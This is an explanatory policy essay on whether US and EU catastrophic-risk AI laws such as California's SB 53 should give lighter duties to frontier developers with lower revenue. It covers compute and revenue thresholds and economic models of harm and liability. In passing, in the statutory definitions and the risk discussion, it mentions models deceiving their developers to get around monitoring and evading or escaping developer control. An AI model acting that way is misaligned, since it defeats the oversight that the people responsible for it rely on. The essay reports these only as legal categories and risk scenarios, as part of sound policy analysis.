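# Should catastrophic-risk AI rules exempt developers by firm size?

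## What catastrophic-risk rules require, and how they sort developers by size

Catastrophic-risk AI laws require developers of the most powerful models to plan for, disclose and report the risk that a model will help cause mass casualties or enormous economic damage. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York finalized its version in March 2026, Illinois added a third in July, and members of Congress have proposed a national one. The European Union has related rules for general-purpose models.

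US legislators have used two tests to decide which developers catastrophic-risk rules cover. The amount of computation used to train a model determines whether its developer has any duties, and the developer's annual revenue determines whether it has the heavier ones. The revenue test is contested. A company with few sales can in principle train a dangerous model, but a long list of duties is harder for a small firm to meet than for a large one.

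### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from California's statute, SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied much of it word for word. The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

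- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in share value. It also excludes harms that are large only in total. Ten thousand unconnected frauds of $1 million each would not qualify, because each is far below the threshold.

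Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. All three state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second continuously, would take about 116 days to reach it. Developers must count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, so a model can cross the threshold well after its first version is complete.

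A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system built only to design proteins would probably not qualify, however much compute its developer used. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so a developer may qualify many months before releasing the model.

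A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a conglomerate cannot avoid the classification by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Revenue from any source counts. Because only the previous year's revenue matters, a lab that passes $500 million in March stays in the lower tier until the following January.

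In most of SB 53, the term "catastrophic risk" covers only frontier models, so a danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations does not count as one. California's whistleblower provisions are broader and protect an employee of a frontier developer who reports a danger from any of its foundation models, including those below the threshold.

### What every frontier developer must do

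Four duties fall on every frontier developer in California, whatever its revenue.

A developer below the revenue line must publish a brief transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. All of this could fit on an ordinary product page, and the statute lets a developer include it in a larger document such as a model card (the technical description that companies often issue with a model).

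It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) that results in death or injury, a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Even if no one is injured, they also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

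The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It must not retaliate against or silence employees responsible for addressing these risks who report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to a superior with power to act. It must also tell those employees about their rights.

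New York and Illinois vary these requirements slightly. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Illinois has whistleblower rules close to California's, while the rewritten New York article has no whistleblower section.

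### What only large developers must do

Large frontier developers have those duties and several more. The main one is to publish a safety framework describing how the company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company judges a model's capabilities dangerous, the protections it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with the reason for it.

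In *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the state's approach as very light-touch. They wrote that developers explain in their frameworks whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and that the state sets no particular standard for doing so. A company could therefore comply by writing a thin framework and following it.

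A large developer's transparency report must also summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. The statute requires these summaries only from large developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes them as part of every frontier developer's report.

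Some dangers arise before a model is on sale, while only the company's own staff and systems use it. Large developers must therefore send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one.

So far, only Illinois requires independent audits. Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a company must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The company and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. New York and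 Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

The penalty clauses widen the gap between the tiers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The maximum in New York and in the Illinois General Assembly's text is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. All three states apply these penalties only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model and hides a critical incident has broken the law, but none of the three statutes sets a civil penalty for doing so. Whistleblowing is a partial exception, because California lets courts award legal fees to an employee who successfully sues a frontier developer of any size.

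Another weakness in the lower tier is that smaller developers have no duty to look for incidents, and California's reporting period starts only when the developer discovers one. Only large developers must set out how they test for dangerous capabilities and identify incidents. Deaths and injuries tend to come to light anyway, but a model's deception of its developer may not.

### Full exemptions, tiers and lighter duties

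"Exemption" is a loose word in these debates, and people apply it to three quite different designs.

A full exemption frees a small firm from the whole law. The clearest recent example is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that circulated in Congress in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft counts a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million. A startup with $10 million in sales and ample investor funding could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and have no obligations under the draft. In California, the same startup would have to report incidents and publish the short transparency report.

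All three state laws tier their duties by developer size. Every covered developer must report incidents, and large developers must also produce safety frameworks.

Rules can also give small developers a lighter form of the same duty. The best example in current law is the transparency report, which small and large developers must both publish, though the required contents differ. The rule against misleading statements works similarly. It prohibits all developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and also prohibits large developers from making them about whether they follow their own frameworks.

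If small companies are fully exempt, officials may never learn that one has trained a frontier model. Officials learn more under tiered duties, but a smaller developer has to publish the short transparency report only when it makes the model available to others. If it keeps the model for its own use, it publishes nothing and sends the state no summary of internal risk, so officials would hear of the model only if something went wrong or an employee came forward.

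### The coverage tests compared

A coverage test is the condition that determines who must follow a law. The table below compares the tests in the main US laws and federal proposals with the European one.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who has any duties | Who has the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Those developers whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year |
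| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same test as California | Same test as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Same test as California | Same test as California |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Its frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
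| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Bill before Congress, since revised | Frontier developers, with requirements that vary by size | The largest frontier developers |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | In force | Providers of models trained with 10^25 operations, or of models that regulators designate on other grounds | No revenue tier |

The state rows match because the later laws followed California's. New York's governor signed that state's law in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) dates the Illinois signature to July 6 and identifies the annual audit as the notable difference from the other two states' laws. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine treats the three laws as a de facto national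 standard because it expects developers of advanced models to operate in all three states.

Federal rules are less settled. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members on July 23, 2026. Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), places it within the broader Great American AI Act. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes it as the frontier-oversight core of that act's draft, turned into a bill in seven weeks. The draft applied the safety framework requirement to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as a news report on ArcaMax noted. That matches California's upper threshold, but the draft also had a lower threshold that no state has. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national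 rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements, which include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, also vary with the developer's size. In early December 2026, "The strongest AI bills yet", an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, counted Trahan's revised version among three major proposals in Congress, alongside Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft named the SAFE AI Act. None of the three was law at that point.

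Europe's test is based only on the model. Its default threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American one. According to a description quoted in the California committee's September analysis, the regulator can instead use the number of parameters, dataset size, the cost or energy use of training, scores on capability tests, or reach (for example, at least 10,000 registered business users). A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a model that the numerical thresholds miss. None of these criteria is the company's revenue, though several will tend to correlate with its size.

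The lower compute line has American supporters and critics too. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill written by the AI developer Anthropic for treating models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he expects the draft to eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, including startups. His complaint shows that while compute is expensive, a compute line also works as a rough test of firm size, since lowering it brings in smaller firms.

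### Where the $500 million line came from

When SB 53 reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025, it relied on compute alone and had no revenue test. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The July draft of SB 53 contained a proposed finding that the 10^26 threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars", which would have made a separate test of firm size redundant. The enacted law does not contain that finding.

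At the July hearing the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add a second condition for being a "large developer": annual gross revenue above $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), gives the purpose as sparing smaller startups an undue burden. It traces the figure to a transparency framework published nine days before by Anthropic, a company the law would regulate. Every duty in the bill then fell on large developers, so firms below $100 million were fully exempt. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the bill at this stage, counted only two developers known to have met both conditions.

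Amendments in September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The committee's second analysis lists this among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including the removal of the audit duty and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The same amendments created the lower tier, so frontier developers earning under $100 million, whom the July version would have exempted, had to report incidents and publish the short transparency report. Those earning between $100 million and $500 million no longer faced most of the duties in the July version.

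The higher figure did not win over the main business groups. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wrote that the bill should be based on "model risk, not developer size", and they quoted the expert working group that Newsom had convened after his veto. That group had cautioned against customary developer measures such as revenue, because small firms can build influential and risky models, while a revenue test may cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. In July, the committee had cited the same group's advice that a compute threshold works best as a first filter, and had offered the revenue test in response. The group's report supports adding another criterion to compute, but gives little support for choosing revenue.

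Even so, other states adopted California's threshold. New York's original RAISE Act had combined 10^26 operations with compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), so it measured a developer's spending rather than its revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the March 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure. Illinois then adopted the same figure, so ten months after California's late amendment, every state law of this kind set the threshold at $500 million.

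In SB 53's findings, California's legislators say they aim to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledge that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may call for more legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, though only the legislature can act on its advice. The department's recommended definition of "large frontier developer" must fit "well-resourced" developers. The law currently uses revenue as a proxy for resources, but a lab can have billions of dollars from investors and hardly any revenue.

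## The case for full duties on any developer of a dangerous model

Catastrophic-risk laws exist because a model might help someone kill many people or do enormous damage. Whether a model can do so depends on its capabilities, such as how much practical help it gives with a pathogen or how well it breaks into computer networks, and those capabilities do not change with the developer's income. Opponents of size exemptions therefore argue that if the danger is grave enough to justify the duties, it justifies them for anyone who builds a dangerous model, regardless of revenue.

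Training a powerful model is expensive, so rich companies are more likely to build one, although how closely compute tracks capability is disputed. Supporters of SB 53 relied on this link between wealth and powerful models. The advocacy group Encode (2025) argued in a coalition letter that the largest developers with the most advanced systems may pose the highest risks. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, similarly describes the companies above the revenue threshold as the most powerful and potentially the riskiest. In a letter of support that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in its September 2025 analysis, Anthropic called smaller companies less likely to develop powerful models.

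These generalizations are probably right, but they do little to justify a revenue test. Revenue matters under SB 53 only once a company is a frontier developer, so the test makes a difference only to the rare small firm that has become one. That such firms are rare is no reason to impose lighter duties on them.

### The reasoning in SB 53

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who now heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, criticized SB 53's revenue threshold while the bill was still before the legislature. In *More on SB 53* (2025), an issue of the newsletter Getting Out of Control, he called the threshold politically understandable but "logically inconsistent". He wrote that a model trained with 10^26 operations does not become safer just because a lean startup trained it.

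Chilson argues that if legislators believe the danger is real, their own reasoning rules out the exemption. He himself thinks the risks are small and that the bill's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. He also accepts the practical case for exempting small firms, since expensive compliance could protect incumbents. A reader could accept his argument and conclude either that every frontier developer should have the full duties or that none should.

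He also points out that a large buyer could get around the law by outsourcing the regulated work to a smaller, exempt company. The rule that counts affiliates' revenue would not stop this, because a big customer or a minority investor does not control the smaller company.

The legislature partly concedes the point in its own findings, which appear in AGORA's copy of the enacted text. It warns that smaller companies' models may in future "pose significant catastrophic risk", which Chilson reads as all but an admission that the exemption is provisional. The exemption is even harder to reconcile with the stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, because a startup that trains a frontier model is not behind by the statute's own definition. The compute threshold already excuses the companies that legislators had in mind, so the revenue threshold only adds an exemption for small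 companies that do train frontier models.

Business groups have made the capability argument too, but they have conflated small models with small developers. A coalition letter from SIIA (2024), a software trade association, opposed SB 1047 because smaller models can present much greater risks than large ones. Newsom's veto message made a similar point about smaller, specialized models. Both were objections to measuring models by compute. A year later, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations reused the letter's warning about "small but malicious models" to oppose measuring developers by revenue. But a developer's size does not determine the size of its models, so evidence about small models does not settle how to treat small developers.

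### Four kinds of threshold

The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto treated the question more systematically in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), sorting thresholds by what they measure and giving a precedent for each from another field of law.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere | When a developer can know the figure |
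|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Workplace injury logs: partial exemption for firms with at most 10 employees | Before training |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Clean Air Act permits: plants emitting 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model itself | Score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products: at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
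| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules for online platforms: at least 45 million monthly users | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues' default advice is to choose a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule. Headcount or revenue may be appropriate if the purpose is to encourage startups, but results from tests of dangerous capabilities fit better if the purpose is to discourage their misuse. By that standard, a law about weapons and cyberattacks should base its threshold on the model. They call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable", citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of an influential model. They add that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by a conventional measure such as headcount.

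This advice also shows where Chilson's charge of inconsistency goes too far. A legislature can want both to prevent catastrophes and to encourage startups, and it can trade some of one for the other without contradicting itself. California's findings mention both aims. The capability argument does establish that the exemption sacrifices some safety, and that its defenders have to show the sacrifice is justified.

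A capability-based law would be hard to apply because nobody has a ready-made capability test. Test results arrive only after training, too late to trigger duties that should govern the training itself. The working group also considered it unsettled which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough to base legal duties on. Impact is even harder to measure for open models, because their developers may not know who uses them. And where companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not, as happened under an earlier New York AI law. Without considering revenue, a capability-based law could still follow the group's advice to use compute as a first filter, then use test results to determine how much more a developer had to do.

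### How a developer's size affects expected harm

Even if capability is what makes a model dangerous, it is not the only thing that determines how much harm to expect. A rough formula separates the parts:

Expected harm = capability × chance of misuse or accident × reach × damage

Capability here is the chance that a serious attempt at mass harm succeeds because of the model's help. The second term is the chance that a person with access makes such an attempt and gets past the safeguards, or that the model does something comparable by accident. Reach is the number of people with access, and damage is the loss if the attempt succeeds. When capability is close to zero, so is the product, whoever the developer is. The developer's size can affect the second term and reach, raising one while lowering the other.

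In an example with invented numbers, two developers have equally capable models, but the large one has 100 million users and the small one has 100,000. If one user in 10 million would seriously attempt mass harm in a given year, the large developer has ten such users and the small one has, on average, 0.01. Suppose the large developer's safeguards fail 1 percent of the time and the small developer's fail 10 percent of the time, because it has fewer safety staff. The large developer can then expect 0.1 unblocked attempts a year and the small one 0.001. The small developer expects a hundred times fewer because it has so few users, despite its worse safeguards.

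Theft adds to the risk from both developers, because an attacker who steals the model's weights can remove the safeguards and does not need to be a customer. If the yearly chance of such a theft is 0.1 percent at the large developer and 5 percent at the small one, the totals rise to 0.101 and 0.051 unblocked attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a success causes $10 billion in damage, expected harm is about $10 million a year from the large developer and $5 million from the small one, a twofold difference instead of the hundredfold difference without theft.

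The result depends heavily on the theft figure. If the small lab were as secure as the large one, its expected harm would be only about $200,000 a year. A small lab may be less secure because it can afford fewer security specialists, but it also has fewer employees who could leak the weights and may attract less attention from thieves. Accident records from the chemical industry are perhaps the closest available evidence on whether small firms are generally more dangerous.

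The example probably understates the risk from the small firm, because it assumes that dangerous users choose a developer the same way the public does. A determined attacker can compare developers and will prefer the one with the weakest safeguards. A small customer base also gives no protection if the developer publishes the model's weights, or if the model escapes control inside the company before anyone has bought access.

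Small developers may do less harm because fewer people use their models, but a count of users would measure that use more directly than revenue does.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A developer of any size could face lawsuits after a catastrophe, but the threat of being sued works least well at keeping firms careful when they have little to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes parties who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything.

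Suppose a firm with assets A spends x on care, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that causes a loss L. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. If the firm is liable for any accident it causes and cares only about its expected costs, it will instead minimize x + p(x)A, because it can't pay more than it has. When A is far below L, the firm gains little from lowering p(x), so it spends too little on care.

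Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. A $4 million program of testing and security would cut the chance to 1 in 5,000. That lowers expected harm from $10 million to $2 million a year, so the program is worth twice what it costs.

| | Firm with $20 billion in assets | Firm with $200 million in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose in an accident | $10 billion | $200 million |
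| Expected yearly liability without the program | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly liability with the program | $2 million | $40,000 |
| What the program saves the firm | $8 million | $160,000 |
| Does it pay $4 million for the program? | Yes | No |

The smaller firm may also build a model whose costs to society exceed its benefits. Suppose the model earns $5 million a year, which is its whole benefit to society. Even with the program, it costs society $6 million a year, of which $4 million is for precautions and $2 million is remaining expected harm. The small firm still builds it, skips the program, and expects to clear $4.8 million.

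Courts could soften the effect by holding firms liable only for negligence. A firm that takes proper care would then owe nothing, which gives it more reason to take care. In this example, the program becomes worth buying for firms with more than $4 billion in assets, compared with $5 billion under strict liability. The $200 million firm is far below both thresholds. It also has little reason to insure itself, because 98 percent of the premium for full coverage would go toward losses it would never have to bear.

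Shavell finds limits in every remedy he considers. Compulsory insurance encourages care only if insurers can observe how careful the firm is. A minimum-assets rule shuts out some firms that could pay for the harm they should expect to cause, though not for the worst case. Direct safety regulation makes firms take precautions in advance, but its quality depends on the regulator's knowledge, and it does not discourage projects that are too risky to be worthwhile.

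Regulation, the remedy at issue in the exemption debate, can require developers to publish and follow a safety framework before any disaster occurs. Anyone can check whether a firm has published one, and a firm with $200 million can pay a $1 million fine. Exempting small firms removes this kind of duty from the companies least deterred by the threat of lawsuits. In California, the duty would only partly make up for that weak deterrence, because the state sets no particular standard that a framework must meet.

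Revenue is also an imperfect guide to which firms are judgment-proof. The problem depends on a firm's assets relative to the harm it could do, so a lab with no sales but $3 billion from investors has a good deal to lose. Many companies with revenue above $500 million would still fall short of the $5 billion break-even point, and Shavell observes that some accidents could exhaust the holdings of even large enterprises. Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out that the kind of precaution matters too. One that halved a $10 billion loss would be worthless to the $200 million firm, which would go bankrupt either way. These points support rules for large developers as well, but not looser rules for small ones.

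### Firms behind the frontier

A harder objection is that most small developers add little danger, because better models are already available. If a terrorist can already get help from a leading company's model, a startup's weaker one makes no difference. The working group's advice supports this objection. It told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what society already faces from existing technology.

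The objection is right for some models. If anyone can download a more capable model with no safeguards, a startup's weaker model gives attackers very little. But the startup's model should be compared only with models that attackers can actually use. A leading company's model may be able to explain how to make a pathogen but reliably refuse to do so, so a startup's model that is a year behind could still be the first to give attackers the answer.

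Marginal risk also doesn't carry over easily to accidents. Each additional model capable of evading its developer's control adds another chance of an accident, however many such models already exist. A model can also be dangerous while trailing the leaders. Once the leading models can help build a weapon, the followers will later reach the same level, even if the leaders have advanced further by then. The delay helps if defenders use it, for instance to fix software flaws that the leading models have found. It probably helps less with biological weapons, where a defense may take years to develop.

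California's legislators accepted a narrow version of the objection. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly available information only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a search engine, but not a competitor's model. Without that restriction, two companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's model to argue that its own added no risk.

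Even where the objection succeeds, it concerns a model's capability, not its developer's size. It would excuse a giant corporation with a mediocre model but not a ten-person lab with a leading one. It also depends on knowing that a model is behind in the areas that matter. General benchmarks may not reveal that, since a model can be ordinary overall and unusually good at virology. The developer would have to test for dangerous capabilities to find out, and under SB 53 a frontier developer below the revenue line has no duty to do so. A law based on marginal risk would require every frontier developer to run those tests, and would then allow lighter duties for any developer, whatever its revenue, whose results showed that its model added little risk.

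## The case for lighter duties on small developers

Supporters of lighter duties for small developers argue that heavy rules cost these companies too much for the harm the rules prevent, even if a small company could train a dangerous model. Many compliance costs are the same for a company of 20 people as for one of 20,000, and a small company usually has fewer users. Heavy rules may also protect the leading companies from competition. Lighter duties for small developers could let governments' few AI experts spend their time on the largest ones.

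The moderate version of this view is that small frontier developers should have fewer duties than large ones, as in the three state laws. The strong version is that they should have none, as in the Great American AI Act draft for companies with revenue of $50 million or less. Politicians tend not to distinguish between them. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", which is the moderate view. But Ripon Advance also quotes him as saying that the bill focuses on a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem", which sounds like the strong one.

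### The economics of tiered rules

Economists have a formal case for treating small firms differently. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modeled an industry whose output harms outsiders and a government that taxes the output to reduce the harm. Collecting the tax costs both the firm and the government money. If this administrative cost is lower per unit for large firms, a tiered scheme can, under some conditions, make some people better off than a uniform scheme would and nobody worse off. Kaplow (2017) points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that the government in this model can observe each firm's type, meaning roughly how productive it is. The result depends on this assumption, and real regulators usually cannot observe a firm's type.

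In *Does Size Matter?* (2004), the legal scholar C. Steven Bradford used a simpler model that fits AI rules better because it deals with ordinary requirements, not taxes. He divides the cost of a rule into a fixed part and a part that grows with the size of the firm or transaction. A company selling securities, for instance, must prepare much the same disclosure document whether it is raising $1 million or $100 million. Similarly, a developer writing a safety framework must cover the same ten topics whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Large firms can also hire specialists for such work, while a small firm has to divert someone from another job, and at a small lab that person may be one of its few safety researchers.

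The harm that a rule prevents, Bradford argues, depends almost entirely on how much of the regulated activity a firm carries out. If costs and benefits both rise in a straight line, applying the rule to a firm of size S gives:

Cost = F + aS

Benefit = bS

Let S be a developer's size, F the fixed cost of compliance, a the extra compliance cost per unit of size, and b the expected harm prevented per unit of size. An exemption is worthwhile when the compliance cost it saves exceeds the extra expected harm it allows, which happens when S is less than F ÷ (b − a).

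In a hypothetical example, a ventilation rule for workshops that use a toxic solvent costs each workshop $20,000 a year plus $100 per worker, and prevents $900 of harm per worker. Each worker adds $800 of net benefit, so the rule breaks even at 25 workers. For a workshop with 10 workers, the rule costs $21,000 and prevents $9,000 of harm, so an exemption saves a net $12,000. For one with 100 workers, it costs $30,000 and prevents $90,000 of harm.

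The exemption also has costs. Officials must check who qualifies, firms must work out whether they do, and some will reorganize to get under the size threshold. If these costs total $3,000 a year for each exempt workshop, the break-even size drops to about 21 workers. If they exceed $20,000, no workshop should be exempt.

Richard Pierce, another legal scholar, argued against special treatment for small firms in *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998). By Bradford's account, Pierce held that small firms cause more than their share of the harms that regulation exists to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Workplace evidence partly supports him. RAND's *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* notes that earlier research found higher rates of deaths and serious injuries at small work sites. But a small site may belong to a big company, and RAND researchers found fewer deaths at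 small businesses' sites than at sites of the same size owned by medium-size companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tailored regulation may not spell relief*.

Bradford replies that even if Pierce is right, some firms will still be too small to be worth regulating. Suppose the rule still prevents $90,000 of harm at a workshop with 100 workers, but the harm prevented grows with the square root of the workforce, so that small workshops account for more than their share. The rule would then prevent about $28,500 of harm at the 10-worker workshop, more than its $21,000 cost. The break-even size would fall from 25 workers to about 5, but a person working alone would still pay $20,100 to prevent $9,000 of harm.

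### When one small firm can cause a catastrophe

Bradford's reply works only if the benefit of regulating a firm falls to zero as the firm's size does. That assumption is reasonable for pollution, since a factory with no output does not pollute. It is much less reasonable for frontier models, because a lab with no customers may still hold a model that would be catastrophic if someone stole it or it escaped the lab's control.

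The formula can allow for this by adding a fixed benefit, B, for the harm that a rule prevents however small the firm is:

Benefit = B + bS

An exemption is now worthwhile only when S is less than (F − B) ÷ (b − a). If B is greater than F, the break-even size is negative, so no firm is small enough to justify an exemption.

Whether B exceeds F depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and how much the rule reduces its probability. Suppose the full set of duties costs a small lab $2 million a year. The table shows the yearly harm that those duties would prevent under different assumptions, ignoring harms that grow with the lab's size.

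| Loss from one catastrophe | Harm prevented if the duties cut the yearly chance by 1 in 20,000 | Harm prevented if they cut it by 1 in 2,000 | Cut needed to justify $2 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50,000 | $500,000 | 1 in 500 |
| $10 billion | $500,000 | $5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| $100 billion | $5 million | $50 million | 1 in 50,000 |

If a catastrophe would cause $10 billion in losses, the exemption is worthwhile if the rule would cut the yearly chance of one by 1 in 20,000, but not if it would cut it by 1 in 2,000. Nobody has the data to choose between these estimates. Officials can count injuries at workshops and adjust a safety exemption after a few years, but they can't learn from experience which estimate of catastrophic risk reduction is right.

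Wrongly imposing the duties wastes at most $2 million a year per lab, while wrongly exempting a lab could cost society $48 million a year on the table's most pessimistic assumptions. This difference favors regulation only if the duties reduce the risk. Without that condition, a large enough imagined loss would justify almost any rule. If a lab writes a safety framework, publishes it and carries on as before, the duties prevent nothing, and exempting the lab saves money however large the possible loss. Defenders of lighter duties therefore have good reason to ask for evidence that frameworks change what small labs do.

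Supporters of lighter duties make a weaker argument when they claim that a rule must be wrong if it would put small firms out of business. Bradford's formula counts the cost of a firm's cheapest response to a rule, which may be to close. Suppose a lab's model is worth $1.5 million a year and creates $2 million a year in expected harm. Full duties would cost $2 million and halve the harm, so the lab would close rather than comply. Closing would give up $1.5 million in value but remove all $2 million of expected harm, leaving society $500,000 a year better off. An exemption would seem justified only if one assumed that the lab would comply, spending $2 million to prevent $1 million in harm. An investor could answer that a startup's value this year is a poor guide to what it may become. That is a fair objection to the $1.5 million figure, but it doesn't support the general claim that a rule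 has to let every firm survive.

Kaplow reaches a related conclusion in a more detailed model, in which firms choose how much to produce and even regulated output does some harm. Compliance costs burden firms but also discourage harmful output, so higher costs do not necessarily justify a larger exemption, and the best policy can be no exemption. Exemptions can also shift harmful activity toward exempt firms, so a regulator who looks only at the harm small firms cause today may underestimate the harm from exempting them.

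### Rules that protect incumbents

Another objection is that fixed costs can reduce competition. If a rule is expensive enough to drive out weaker firms and deter new ones, supply falls and prices rise, and the surviving companies may gain more from higher prices than they spend on compliance. Large companies could therefore want costly rules. Bradford describes this mechanism but calls the limited evidence for it mixed.

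In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for state rules that he said were damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

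By October 2026 Sacks had left that position, and his objection to the federal bill that Anthropic had drafted was narrower. He wrote in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St. that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". On November 30 he added that the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded labs an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models use about 100 times that much compute. The 10,000 chips that would take 116 days to reach California's threshold would reach 10^25 in less than 12 days. As chips improve, a fixed threshold covers more companies each year, which is presumably why Sacks wrote that the bill would "eventually" cover most of Silicon Valley.

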